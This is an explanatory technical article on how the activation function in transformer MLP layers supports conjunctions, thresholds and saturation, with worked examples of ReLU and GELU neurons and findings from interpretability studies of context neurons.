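# What the non-linearity does in transformer MLPs: conjunctions, thresholds, saturation and activation range

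## What does the non-linearity do inside an MLP layer?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It has two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which many papers call "feed-forward layers", work on each position separately. An MLP layer computes thousands of weighted sums of the numbers stored at a position, passes each sum through a simple curved function, and combines the results using a second set of weights. The curved function is called the non-linearity, or activation function.

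One line of algebra shows why an MLP layer needs a non-linearity, but it is less settled what trained models use it for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a network's weights and activations to work out how it computes its outputs, have suggested several uses, including detecting combinations of words and keeping numbers at a manageable size.

### The residual stream and the MLP formula

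Tokens are often smaller than words. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) splits "Eiffel Tower" into four: "E", "iff", "el" and " Tower". For each token the model keeps a vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. In Pythia 6.9B, the largest open model in that study, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Some 2026 designs complicate this plain sum. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes a wider residual path in DeepSeek V4 and attention-weighted links between layers in Kimi K3.

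Write x for the residual vector as it enters the MLP, after a normalisation step that rescales it. The layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

and adds the result to the stream. W_in has one row for each neuron, typically four times as many rows as x has entries, which makes 16,384 neurons per layer in Pythia 6.9B. A row of W_in times x, plus that neuron's bias, gives the neuron's pre-activation. The non-linearity σ acts on each pre-activation by itself, and W_out turns the resulting activations back into a vector of the original size.

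For example, suppose a toy neuron takes an input x with two entries and has input weights (1, −2), bias 0.5 and output weights (0.2, 0.4). Its non-linearity σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For x = (3, 1), the pre-activation is 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the neuron adds (0.3, 0.6) to the stream. For x = (1, 2), the pre-activation is 1 − 4 + 0.5 = −2.5, and the neuron adds nothing. Without the ReLU, it would have added (−0.5, −1.0).

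Now take σ out of the whole layer:

W_out · (W_in · x + b_in) + b_out = (W_out · W_in) · x + (W_out · b_in + b_out)

The first bracket is a single square matrix and the second is a constant vector, so the two weight matrices and thousands of neurons reduce to one affine map (a linear map plus a constant). With d entries in x and 4d neurons, the layer holds 8d² weights, while the collapsed map has d² (about 134 million against 17 million in Pythia 6.9B), so seven eighths of the weights add nothing to what the layer can compute. Adding more layers does not help, because applying several affine maps in sequence gives another affine map. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warn in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* that a network without an activation function is only a "deep linear classifier". A transformer without σ would still have some non-linearity in its attention and normalisation steps, but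 each MLP would be only an affine map.

In an affine layer, adding a property A to the input shifts the output by the same vector whether or not another property B is present. Adding both properties can therefore only shift the output by the sum of the two separate shifts, and the tenth piece of evidence for a conclusion can't have more or less weight than the first.

### ReLU, GELU and SiLU

Three functions cover most of the history of transformer MLPs. As *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) sets out, each multiplies its input z by a gate F(z) that lies between 0 and 1:

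- ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The gate is a step, 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z.
- GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal: the probability that a draw from the bell curve falls below z.
- SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Many papers call it Swish.

Hendrycks and Gimpel derived GELU from a neuron that passes its input z through with probability Φ(z) and otherwise outputs zero. Its average output for a given z is z · Φ(z), which GELU computes directly.

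| z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.76 |

GELU and SiLU are smooth and dip below zero for negative inputs. GELU has a minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75, and SiLU has a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28. Far from zero, both approach ReLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel give a good approximation to GELU, z · sigmoid(1.702z), which is SiLU with both axes shrunk by a factor of 1.702. A network can absorb that factor into its weights, so a GELU neuron can do almost exactly what a SiLU neuron can.

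The output of a single ReLU, GELU or SiLU neuron has no upper bound. A pre-activation of 50 comes out as 50, and one of 500 as 500. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) calls this the "open positive tail". These functions level off only on the negative side, whereas the older sigmoid and tanh functions level off on both. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which the non-linearity of a single neuron caps strong evidence.

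### Gated layers, and which models use what

Most current models have changed the layer as well as the curve. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several gated MLPs, among them SwiGLU:

SwiGLU(x) = W_out · [SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x)]

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each neuron now has two sets of input weights. One feeds a SiLU, the other stays linear, and the neuron's activation is the product of the two results. Without the SiLU, the neuron would still multiply two linear functions, and their product is not linear, so the collapse described above would not happen.

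The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. On held-out text, the log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU and 1.683 with SiLU. The spread among those three is about the same size as the variation between repeated shorter training runs. SwiGLU reached 1.636, so in that test adding the gate mattered much more than the choice among the plain curves. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gated layers' success, attributing it to "divine benevolence", and six years later *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

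The original transformer used ReLU, and BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, according to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026). Gated layers have since largely replaced both in models with a public architecture. *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names SwiGLU as the most widely adopted kind, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. An open model family released in November also uses SwiGLU (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). Google's Gemma models instead use GeGLU, which has a GELU in the gate. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) examines both variants. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses the square of ReLU. Many of these are mixture-of-experts models, which replace one large MLP with many small ones, each with its own non-linearity, and run only a few per token.

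Two recent designs limit the size of a neuron's activation, which SiLU alone does not do. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports clamping the linear branch of SwiGLU to between −10 and 10 and capping the gate branch at 10. Kimi K3's model card lists a function called SiTU-GLU, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives its formula, which is SwiGLU with smooth caps of 4 on the gate's input and 25 on the linear branch. In both designs, no neuron's activation can exceed 100 in size.

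### Features, superposition, keys and values

Proposals about what neurons compute usually describe the computation in terms of "features". Gurnee and colleagues use the word for a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as "this text is French", but note that the field has no agreed definition. The working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If the residual vector has a large component along the "French" direction, the feature is strongly present, and a later layer can read it by taking a dot product with that direction. The main argument for this assumption is that a network built from matrix multiplications can read features this way with little computation. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues called the empirical support for it slim.

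A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, but a language model plausibly tracks far more than d features. In superposition, the model represents these features along directions that overlap. The overlap causes interference, where one feature produces a false signal for another. For example, if feature A lies along (1, 0) and feature B along (0.6, 0.8), a readout for B returns 0.6 when only A is present, at strength 1. Spaces with thousands of dimensions allow much smaller overlaps, but the small errors from many features can add up.

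The non-linearity can influence which directions features lie along. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads or writes it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so its individual coordinates have no special standing. An MLP's hidden layer is different because the non-linearity acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), for example, but rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The neurons are therefore distinguished axes, and there is some reason to expect features to line up with them during training. Often they don't, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues mention one in an image model that responds to cat heads,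 the fronts of cars, and paws. They regard superposition as a plausible cause of polysemanticity.

A rewriting of the MLP formula gives each neuron a part to play. Let k_i be neuron i's row of input weights and v_i its column of output weights. Then

MLP(x) = Σ_i σ(k_i · x + b_i) · v_i + b_out

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret k_i as a key that matches some pattern in the input, and v_i as the value the neuron writes when its key matches. These are distinct from the keys and values in attention layers. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer ReLU model and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Fragments often shared a last word, such as "substitutes", in the lower layers, and more often shared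 a topic, such as television shows, in the upper layers.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the text fragment that activated the neuron most strongly. The words almost never matched in the first ten layers, but agreement rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. Single neurons also rarely determined a layer's output. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every neuron in it.

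In the key-value picture, σ allows keys to be switched on or off. Without it, every key would contribute on every input, with a positive or negative coefficient, and the layer would collapse to a single matrix. A SwiGLU layer computes the same kind of sum, with the product of its two branches as the coefficient. Because that product can be positive or negative, a neuron can write its value or the negative of it. The evidence from the top 25 fragments covers only inputs that match a key very well. It doesn't show how a neuron treats partial matches, which are the subject of most theories about what the non-linearity is for.

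### The proposed roles

The fullest single list of such theories is a short passage in appendix A.14 of Gurnee and colleagues' paper. It starts from the key-value reading, in which a neuron's key might be the sum of the features "Eiffel" and "Tower", and its value the feature "is in Paris". The passage then lists what the non-linearity might add.

| Role | What the non-linearity would do | Example in the appendix |
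|---|---|---|
| Thresholding | Hold back the output until enough evidence is present | "Is in Paris" only if both "Eiffel" and "Tower" are present |
| Saturation | Turn many small clues into a yes-or-no answer | "Is Python code" |
| Memory management | Keep a feature out of the stream until later layers need it, to avoid interference | "Is in Paris", if only middle layers use it |
| Activation range management | Not stated | None |
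| Boolean functions | Respond to a logical combination of features | AND, as ReLU(x + y − 1) |
| Disambiguation | Separate the meanings of one token by its context | "Die" in English, German, Dutch or Afrikaans |

The passage also describes roles for whole layers, such as assembling tokens into concepts early in the network and turning concepts back into tokens at the end.

These are conjectures. They come from an appendix of frequently asked questions, in an answer about which "conceptual models" of MLP layers are possible, and they are worded with "might", "may" and "could". Disambiguation is the only role for which the appendix cites neurons that other researchers had already observed. Activation range management gets one sentence, "Another possible role is that of activation range management", with no definition, mechanism or example.

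The six hypothesized roles overlap. The Eiffel Tower example of thresholding is an AND of two features, and so is a neuron that responds to "Die" only in Dutch text. Memory management does not obviously need a non-linearity, since a purely linear layer in the middle of the network could write "is in Paris" just as late. Saturation would need a non-linearity that flattens strong evidence, and the functions in use do not. The appendix describes saturation as "the same thresholding" applied to accumulated clues, but a threshold only removes weak evidence.

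Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that many of their intuitions treat GELU as essentially a ReLU, although the Pythia models they studied use GELU. How much this matters depends on the size of the pre-activations. The two functions never differ by more than about 0.17, which is negligible for a neuron with a pre-activation of 5 but a large share of the output for one near 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the simplification misses something near zero, where GELU is close to quadratic and might let a model express more complicated functions than a switch can. The list also describes neurons with a single set of input weights, as in Pythia, whereas a neuron in a SwiGLU model has two.

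## How can one neuron compute the AND of two features?

One neuron can compute the AND in the Eiffel Tower example from Gurnee and colleagues' list. Let x be the strength of an "Eiffel" feature and y the strength of a "Tower" feature, each 1 when present and 0 when absent. Both features must be in the residual stream at the same token for the neuron to combine them. At " Tower", the token's own embedding (the initial vector in the residual stream) supplies y, and attention heads supply x by copying information from earlier tokens. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same arrangement for "social security".

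In that example, the neuron's key is "Eiffel" plus "Tower" and its value is "in Paris". If its bias is −1, and the "Eiffel" and "Tower" directions have length 1 and are at right angles, its activation is ReLU(x + y − 1).

| "Eiffel" (x) | "Tower" (y) | Pre-activation | Activation ("in Paris") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula extends to any number of features. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) prove in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* that the AND of r features is ReLU(sum − r + 1). For three features the bias is −2, so any two of them only bring the pre-activation to 0.

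### Why a linear map gives partial credit

An affine map ax + by + c cannot compute this AND. To output 0 when neither word is present, it needs c = 0. To output 1 when both are present, it then needs a + b = 1. But a is its output for "Eiffel" alone and b is its output for "Tower" alone, so these two outputs must sum to 1, when both should be 0. With equal weights, "Tower" alone produces half of the "in Paris" output. If the map stores Tokyo Tower and Toronto's CN Tower in the same way, "Tower" alone also produces half of the "in Tokyo" output and half of the "in Toronto" output.

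The map could put all the weight on "Eiffel", which would work tolerably here because that word alone suggests Paris. People's names are harder, because you can infer almost nothing about which sport someone plays from "Michael" or "Jordan" alone.

Any affine map f must also miss AND by 0.25 or more on at least one of the four inputs. Every affine map satisfies f(1,1) + f(0,0) = f(1,0) + f(0,1). For AND, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so the absolute errors on the four inputs must add up to at least 1. The map x/2 + y/2 − 1/4 is off by exactly 0.25 on each input, with outputs of −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 for (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1).

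The textbook statement that a linear classifier can compute AND is consistent with this, because the classifier applies a step function, which is a non-linearity, to its weighted sum. In an example from Georgetown University course slides, weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1 give sums of −1, 0, 0 and 1, and the step function turns the positive sum into 1 and the others into 0. The weighted sum alone puts the four cases in the right order, but it does not produce the values 0, 0, 0 and 1 that a later layer would need.

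The distinction matters when researchers look for ANDs inside a model, often with a linear probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues describe a model that represents "red" and "triangle" along separate directions. A probe that adds the two and sets its threshold at 1.5 will pick out red triangles, even if nothing in the model has combined the features. So a successful probe is weak evidence that the model computes the AND.

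### Non-linear excess

A more direct test is to compare a neuron's response to both features with its responses to each alone. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, in the third post of a 2023 series on how language models recall facts, calls the difference the non-linear excess:

excess = f(A and B) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither)

Here f is the neuron's average activation over inputs of each kind. For the name Michael Jordan, "A only" would cover every Michael in the data who isn't a Jordan, such as Michael Smith, and "B only" would cover every Jordan who isn't a Michael, such as Keith Jordan. The last term corrects for the neuron's baseline, which is often far from zero. A linear unit should have an excess of zero. If it outputs 5 for neither feature, 6 for either one alone and 7 for both, its excess is 7 − 6 − 6 + 5 = 0. Without the last term, it would be −5.

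| Unit | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (x + y) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR (at least one) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR (one but not both) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| NOR (neither) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As the NOR row shows, a unit that responds only when both features are absent has the same excess as an AND gate. Any function of two yes-or-no features can be written as a constant plus multiples of x, y and (x AND y), and the excess is the coefficient of (x AND y). For example, NOR is 1 − x − y + (x AND y). The excess alone therefore doesn't identify which gate a neuron implements, so one still has to look at the four averages.

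We can compute the same difference for a whole model, using words in place of features and the model's score for the next token in place of a neuron's activation. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) defines an "AND interaction" for any set of inputs, and for two inputs the formula has the same form as non-linear excess. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, report that the words "strong" and "spatial" together add 0.87 to one model's score for the next token "variation". They first split the score into an AND part and an OR part and take the difference on the AND part only, so 0.87 is not quite the excess of the full score. We also can't tell from a figure for the whole model which neurons or attention heads produced the interaction.

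### OR and XOR from the same parts

Two neurons with the same input weights and different biases are enough for the other common gates:

- OR = ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 1)
- XOR = ReLU(x + y) − 2 · ReLU(x + y − 1)

| Features present | ReLU(x + y) | ReLU(x + y − 1) | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The subtraction happens in the output weights, which can be negative, unlike a ReLU's activation. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that no single ReLU activation can equal OR or XOR. Suppose a neuron has weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b. To output 0 when neither feature is present, it must have b ≤ 0. To output 1 when only one feature is present, whichever it is, both weights must equal 1 − b. When both features are present, the pre-activation is then 2(1 − b) + b = 2 − b, which is at least 2, but the output should be 1 for OR and 0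 for XOR.

The proof concerns the activation itself, but an MLP layer also has output weights and a bias. With these, one neuron can compute OR as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where the output bias supplies the leading 1. When x and y are 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y) is just x + y, which later layers can already read from the residual stream. The AND neuron is therefore the only non-linear part needed in both constructions.

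Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) note in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a linear combination of ANDs can reproduce any Boolean circuit, although a deep circuit may need ANDs of many features at once. This generality is one reason theoretical work on the subject concentrates on AND.

### The same gate with GELU

Replacing ReLU with GELU blurs the gate. How much depends on the size of the weights.

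| Features present | ReLU(x + y − 1) | GELU(x + y − 1) | GELU(x + y − 1.5) | GELU(4(x + y − 1.5)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 1.95 |
| Non-linear excess | 1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 2.05 |

With the original weights, the neuron writes a small amount of "not in Paris" whenever neither word is present, which is nearly always. An output bias of 0.16 would cancel that, but the outputs for zero, one and two words would then be 0, 0.16 and 1. One word alone would produce 16% of the full output, which is still much better than the 50% that a linear map gives.

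Moving the threshold halfway between one feature and two, with no other change, makes the AND less sharp because both cases then fall in GELU's curved region near zero. Also multiplying the weights and bias by 4 gives pre-activations of −2 and 2, where GELU is close to ReLU. The output for one feature is then about 2% of the output for two, and opposite in sign. With a factor of 8, the outputs for zero, one and two features are 0, −0.0001 and 4. The output weights can undo the extra scale, so a sharper AND requires only larger input weights and a more negative bias. A SiLU neuron needs weights about 1.7 times as large for the same sharpness.

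Google DeepMind's team treats GELU as a "soft ReLU" that can implement an AND reasonably well. The team also suggests that a neuron could use GELU's dip below zero, which ReLU lacks. For example, GELU(x + y − 2) outputs about −0.05, −0.16 and 0 when zero, one and two features are present. The non-linear excess is 0.27, but the activation is never positive, so anyone who looked only for strongly activating inputs would miss this gate.

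### Inputs that fool the gate

So far, we have assumed that each feature is either 0 or 1. Ghoukasian and Kratsios claim only that their formulas hold for such inputs, and Hänni and colleagues list this restriction as a limitation of their theory. If "Eiffel" can have strength 2, then x = 2 and y = 0 gives ReLU(2 + 0 − 1) = 1, the same output as when both words are present with strength 1. If x = 0.5 and y = 0.5, the output is 0, although both features are partly present.

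No choice of weights makes a single ReLU neuron activate on (1, 1) but output zero on both (2, 0) and (0, 2). The input (1, 1) is midway between the other two, so its pre-activation is the average of theirs. If the neuron outputs zero on both of those inputs, their pre-activations are zero or negative, so their average is too, and the neuron also outputs zero on (1, 1). The neuron's output depends only on the weighted sum of the features, not on how much each feature contributes to that sum.

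A third feature can also activate the neuron when only one of the two intended features is present. Suppose a "landmark" feature overlaps with the neuron's input weights and adds 0.4 to the pre-activation. At "Tower" in "the Tower of London", the pre-activation is 1 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.4, and the neuron writes some "in Paris". Landmarks and the word "Tower" are correlated, so this error occurs at almost every famous tower. A bias of −1.5 would fix this case, since "Tower" plus "landmark" would reach only −0.1 and "Eiffel Tower" would still reach 0.9. But stray input above 0.5 would still activate the neuron when only one intended feature is present, and a few more overlapping features could add that much.

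Another kind of error appears when one neuron serves two names. Google DeepMind's team considers a neuron that should respond to the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. The simplest version adds up four features, one for each name part, and subtracts 1:

ReLU(Michael + Tim + Jordan + Duncan − 1)

| Name | Pre-activation | Activation | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
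| Tim Duncan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tim Jordan | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Michael Smith | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron computes (Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan) instead of the intended (Michael AND Jordan) OR (Tim AND Duncan). Adjusting the weights can change which wrong names activate it but can't eliminate the error. The pre-activation is affine in the name parts, so the values for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan have the same sum as those for Tim Jordan and Michael Duncan. If the neuron responds to both real players, that sum is positive, so it must also respond to at least one of the made-up names. For example, weights of 2 for Michael, 1 for Tim, 0 for Jordan and 1 for Duncan, with the same bias, stop the neuron from responding to Tim Jordan, but its activation is now 2 for Michael Duncan and 1 for Michael with any other surname.

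Using a separate neuron for each name would avoid the problem but take many neurons. The post offers two hypotheses for how a model could use fewer, though its own measurements on athletes' names are evidence against the simple form of each. In the first, each name has several neurons, and each neuron is shared with a different set of other names, so the correct answers add up while the false matches are spread out. In the second, earlier layers turn each full name into its own direction, nearly at right angles to those of other names, including names that share a part with it. A later neuron can then add the "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" directions without responding much to Tim Jordan, because his direction is no longer a sum of the same parts.

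Adding a condition also removes some false matches. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, found late-layer neurons in a small Pythia model that predict the continuations of common German word sequences only if an earlier "German text" neuron is active. They speculate that the extra condition reduces accidental activations.

### What the margin buys later layers

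The sum x + y is 0 when neither feature is present, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are. The gate ReLU(x + y − 1) maps these sums to 0, 0 and 1. It removes the gap between "none" and "one" and leaves the gap between "one" and "both" unchanged. Because every case that should count as absent now has the same value, a later layer can add the neuron's output to a hundred others without each partial match adding a little false evidence.

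The gap also protects against noise. Hänni and colleagues call a feature linearly represented with interference ε if some fixed readout always returns its value, 0 or 1, to within ε. If ε = 0.1 for both x and y, their sum can be off by up to 0.2. The plain gate then outputs up to 0.2 when only one feature is present, and between 0.8 and 1.2 when both are. A gate with doubled weights and a threshold at the midpoint, ReLU(2(x + y) − 3), outputs exactly 0 when only one feature is present, because its pre-activation is at most −0.6. When both are present, it outputs between 0.6 and 1.4.

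The second gate has a larger error than the plain gate when the conjunction is present, but no error when it is absent. This is better for a pair of words that seldom occur together, because the conjunction is absent at nearly every token. The second gate works as long as ε is at most 0.25. The plain gate can double the error each time, so three in a row could turn an error of 0.1 into 0.8.

If there is no gap between the input values that count as "present" and those that count as "absent", the gate cannot create a clean one in its output. For example, let x and y take any value between −1 and 1, and count a feature as present when its value is above zero. An MLP's output changes continuously with its input, so it must be almost the same for x = 0.001 and x = −0.001 with the same y. It therefore can't be close to 1 whenever both features are present and close to 0 otherwise. Hänni and colleagues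 state a stronger result, that in this setting no MLP layer allows even a linear cut-off to separate "both present" from the rest. That appears to be wrong, because the smaller of x and y is positive exactly when both are, and three ReLU neurons can compute it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − y). But its positive values can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the next layer's input has no gap either.

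Gurnee and colleagues also argue that, in trained models, separating the cases is probably not enough, because if the weakest true match is barely stronger than the strongest false one, any later computation that uses the feature will be noisy. They expect short word sequences to have wide margins. The token before "security" is either "social" or not, so the neuron gets a full unit of input or none. In contrast, whether a text is in French depends on many small clues, so some texts will fall close to any threshold.

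## How do neurons ignore weak evidence and cap strong evidence?

To detect Python code, a neuron has to add up many small clues, such as the word "def", a colon at the end of a line or an indent of four spaces. Each clue also appears in other text ("def" is a keyword in Ruby too), so none is enough on its own to identify Python. We write e for the weighted sum of the clues.

Thresholding means giving no output until the evidence e passes a set level, so a stray "def" in a novel has no effect. Saturation means the output stops increasing once e is high enough, so a file with forty clues that it is Python produces the same output as a file with ten. A single ReLU or GELU neuron with a positive output weight can threshold but can't saturate.

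### A threshold takes one neuron, a step takes two

With ReLU, a negative bias is all a threshold needs. ReLU(e − 1) stays at 0 for every e up to 1. Above that it keeps rising, and at e = 3 it is ten times as large as at e = 1.2. A second neuron with the same input weights and a more negative bias can stop the rise:

step(e) = 2 · [ReLU(e − 1) − ReLU(e − 1.5)]

When e is between 1 and 1.5, only the first neuron is active, and the output rises with a slope of 2. Above 1.5, both neurons are active and their slopes cancel, so the output stays at 2 · [(e − 1) − (e − 1.5)] = 1.

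| Evidence e | ReLU(e − 1) | Step with ReLU | Step with GELU | Step with GELU, inputs × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

With GELU instead of ReLU, the step becomes a gentle slope. Multiplying both pre-activations by 10 and dividing the output by 10 restores the step almost exactly, just as larger weights sharpen an AND gate.

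A curve that is flat, then rises, then is flat again needs at least two ReLU neurons, because it has two bends and each neuron's output bends at only one value of e. A cap without a threshold needs only one neuron if the layer also has an output bias. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − e) equals e up to 1 and stays at 1 after that, because the ReLU term is then zero. However, this function lets weak evidence through unchanged.

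The width of the sloped part determines how much the step amplifies errors. A step that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width w has a slope of 1/w. An error of 0.05 in e has no effect on the flat parts, but it grows to 0.1 on the sloped part of the step above. If w were 0.1, it would grow to 0.5. A steep step is therefore safe only if few texts fall on its sloped part.

Normalisation can also cap a feature. If the "Python" direction has strength c and the rest of the residual vector has length 1, rescaling the vector to length 1 leaves "Python" with a strength of c/√(c² + 1), which is 0.71 for c = 1 and 0.95 for c = 3. But the cap only has much effect when one feature is larger than everything else in the stream combined, which is unlikely for "is Python code".

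### Why a yes-or-no fact calls for a step

The raw evidence e can keep growing after it is clear that a file is Python, which causes errors in later neurons that combine it with something else. Suppose a neuron computes the AND of "the current word is 'return'" (x) and "this is Python" (y) as ReLU(x + y − 1). If y is the raw evidence and has reached 3, the neuron outputs 2 even when the current word isn't "return". If y is the output of the step, it is 1, and the neuron outputs 0 until "return" appears. The step also removes weak evidence. If a text that isn't Python has e = 0.8, the neuron outputs 0.8 at "return" when y is the raw evidence, but 0 when y is the output of the step.

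Probability theory leads to a similar shape. If the clues are independent, each one adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that the text is Python, and the probability is the sigmoid of the total. Log-odds of 3, 6 and 9 correspond to about 95%, 99.8% and 99.99%, so going from 6 to 9 adds only about 0.2 percentage points. On this argument, the curve should have a gentle slope rather than a sharp step, because when the evidence is evenly split between Python and Ruby, a model predicts the next token better by giving some probability to each. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models may treat subtle features such as "is French" as "continuous variables associated with the probability of being present".

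They also remark, in a discussion of overlapping features, that a GELU can easily tell high activations from low ones (thresholding), but that treating medium activations the same as high ones (capping) is much harder.

### Where trained models keep their thresholds

In the formulas above, the bias sets the threshold, but in most trained models that researchers have checked, the bias parameters are far too small to do this. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, split each neuron's average pre-activation in Phi-2, a GELU model with 2.7 billion parameters, into the part from its bias and the part from its input weights. At layer 10, the median neuron had an average pre-activation of −1.25. The median bias was −0.02, and the median contribution from the weights was −1.23.

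The weights can act as a bias because the residual stream has a large component that stays nearly the same from token to token. A slightly negative weight on a constant input lowers the pre-activation by a constant amount. If the pre-activation rests at −1.25, adding 0.5 of evidence changes a GELU neuron's output by only −0.04, while adding 2.25 raises it by 0.97.

Tuomi then removed the constant component from the stream at layer 10, and the share of activations above 0.5 rose from about 1% to nearly 10%. Doubling the component instead lowered the share to about 0.15%. Removing the same amount along a random direction raised the share by only 0.15 percentage points. The decomposition gave similar results in GPT-2 medium, Pythia-1.4B and two SwiGLU models whose gates have no bias parameter, though the effect was weak in one of the SwiGLU models, TinyLlama. The OPT models were the exception,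 because a bias in their normalisation layers cancels the constant component.

This kind of threshold depends on the input. When Tuomi fed Phi-2 a single token repeatedly, normalisation shrank the constant component, and the share of positions at which layer 24 neurons were positive rose from 9% to 79%. Cycling through just four tokens returned the normalisation to its usual level, so ordinary text is far from causing this failure.

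### Context neurons

Neurons that respond to a whole context, such as French text or Python code, are the natural place to look for accumulated evidence. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues searched for them in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They averaged each neuron's activation over a sequence and trained classifiers to predict the sequence's label from these averages. The labels were the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of GitHub files, and the source of documents in the Pile, Pythia's training data. By limiting a classifier to one neuron, they found which neuron predicted a label best.

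An average over a sequence can't distinguish a neuron that responds to French from one that responds only to French nouns, so they also recorded the chosen neurons' activations token by token. They found neurons that were active almost only in one context. For example, one in layer 6 of the 1B model responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Some of the contexts had unexpected boundaries. Many code neurons were inactive inside comments, and the French neuron also responded to French names in texts in other languages.

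Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French sequences by 8% in the 70M model and 0.2% in the 6.9B model, and had little effect on other languages. The 70M model has about 12,000 neurons and the 6.9B model has about 524,000, so the larger model may spread the same work over many more of them.

These results are good evidence that the neurons carry information about context that the model uses, but weaker evidence for a threshold. A purely linear unit could have an output that is on average 0.2 higher in French than in English, with a standard deviation of 1 from token to token. Its average over 400 independent tokens would have a standard deviation of 0.05, so French and English sequences would be four standard deviations apart without any threshold. The token-by-token records avoid this problem, but a neuron may also be silent outside Go because an earlier layer has already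 distinguished Go from other text and passed on a clean signal. Each of these is also a single GELU neuron, which cannot level off by itself as its input keeps growing.

Later work has made single context neurons look less special. Quirke and colleagues tracked a small Pythia model through training and found 229 neurons that at some point identified German text with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of at least 0.85. Many appeared in the same abrupt phase in which the model learned common German three-token sequences. The model's predictions of those sequences came to depend on the most closely studied German neuron only later, through what Quirke and colleagues call a "second-order circuit", assembled from parts that already existed.

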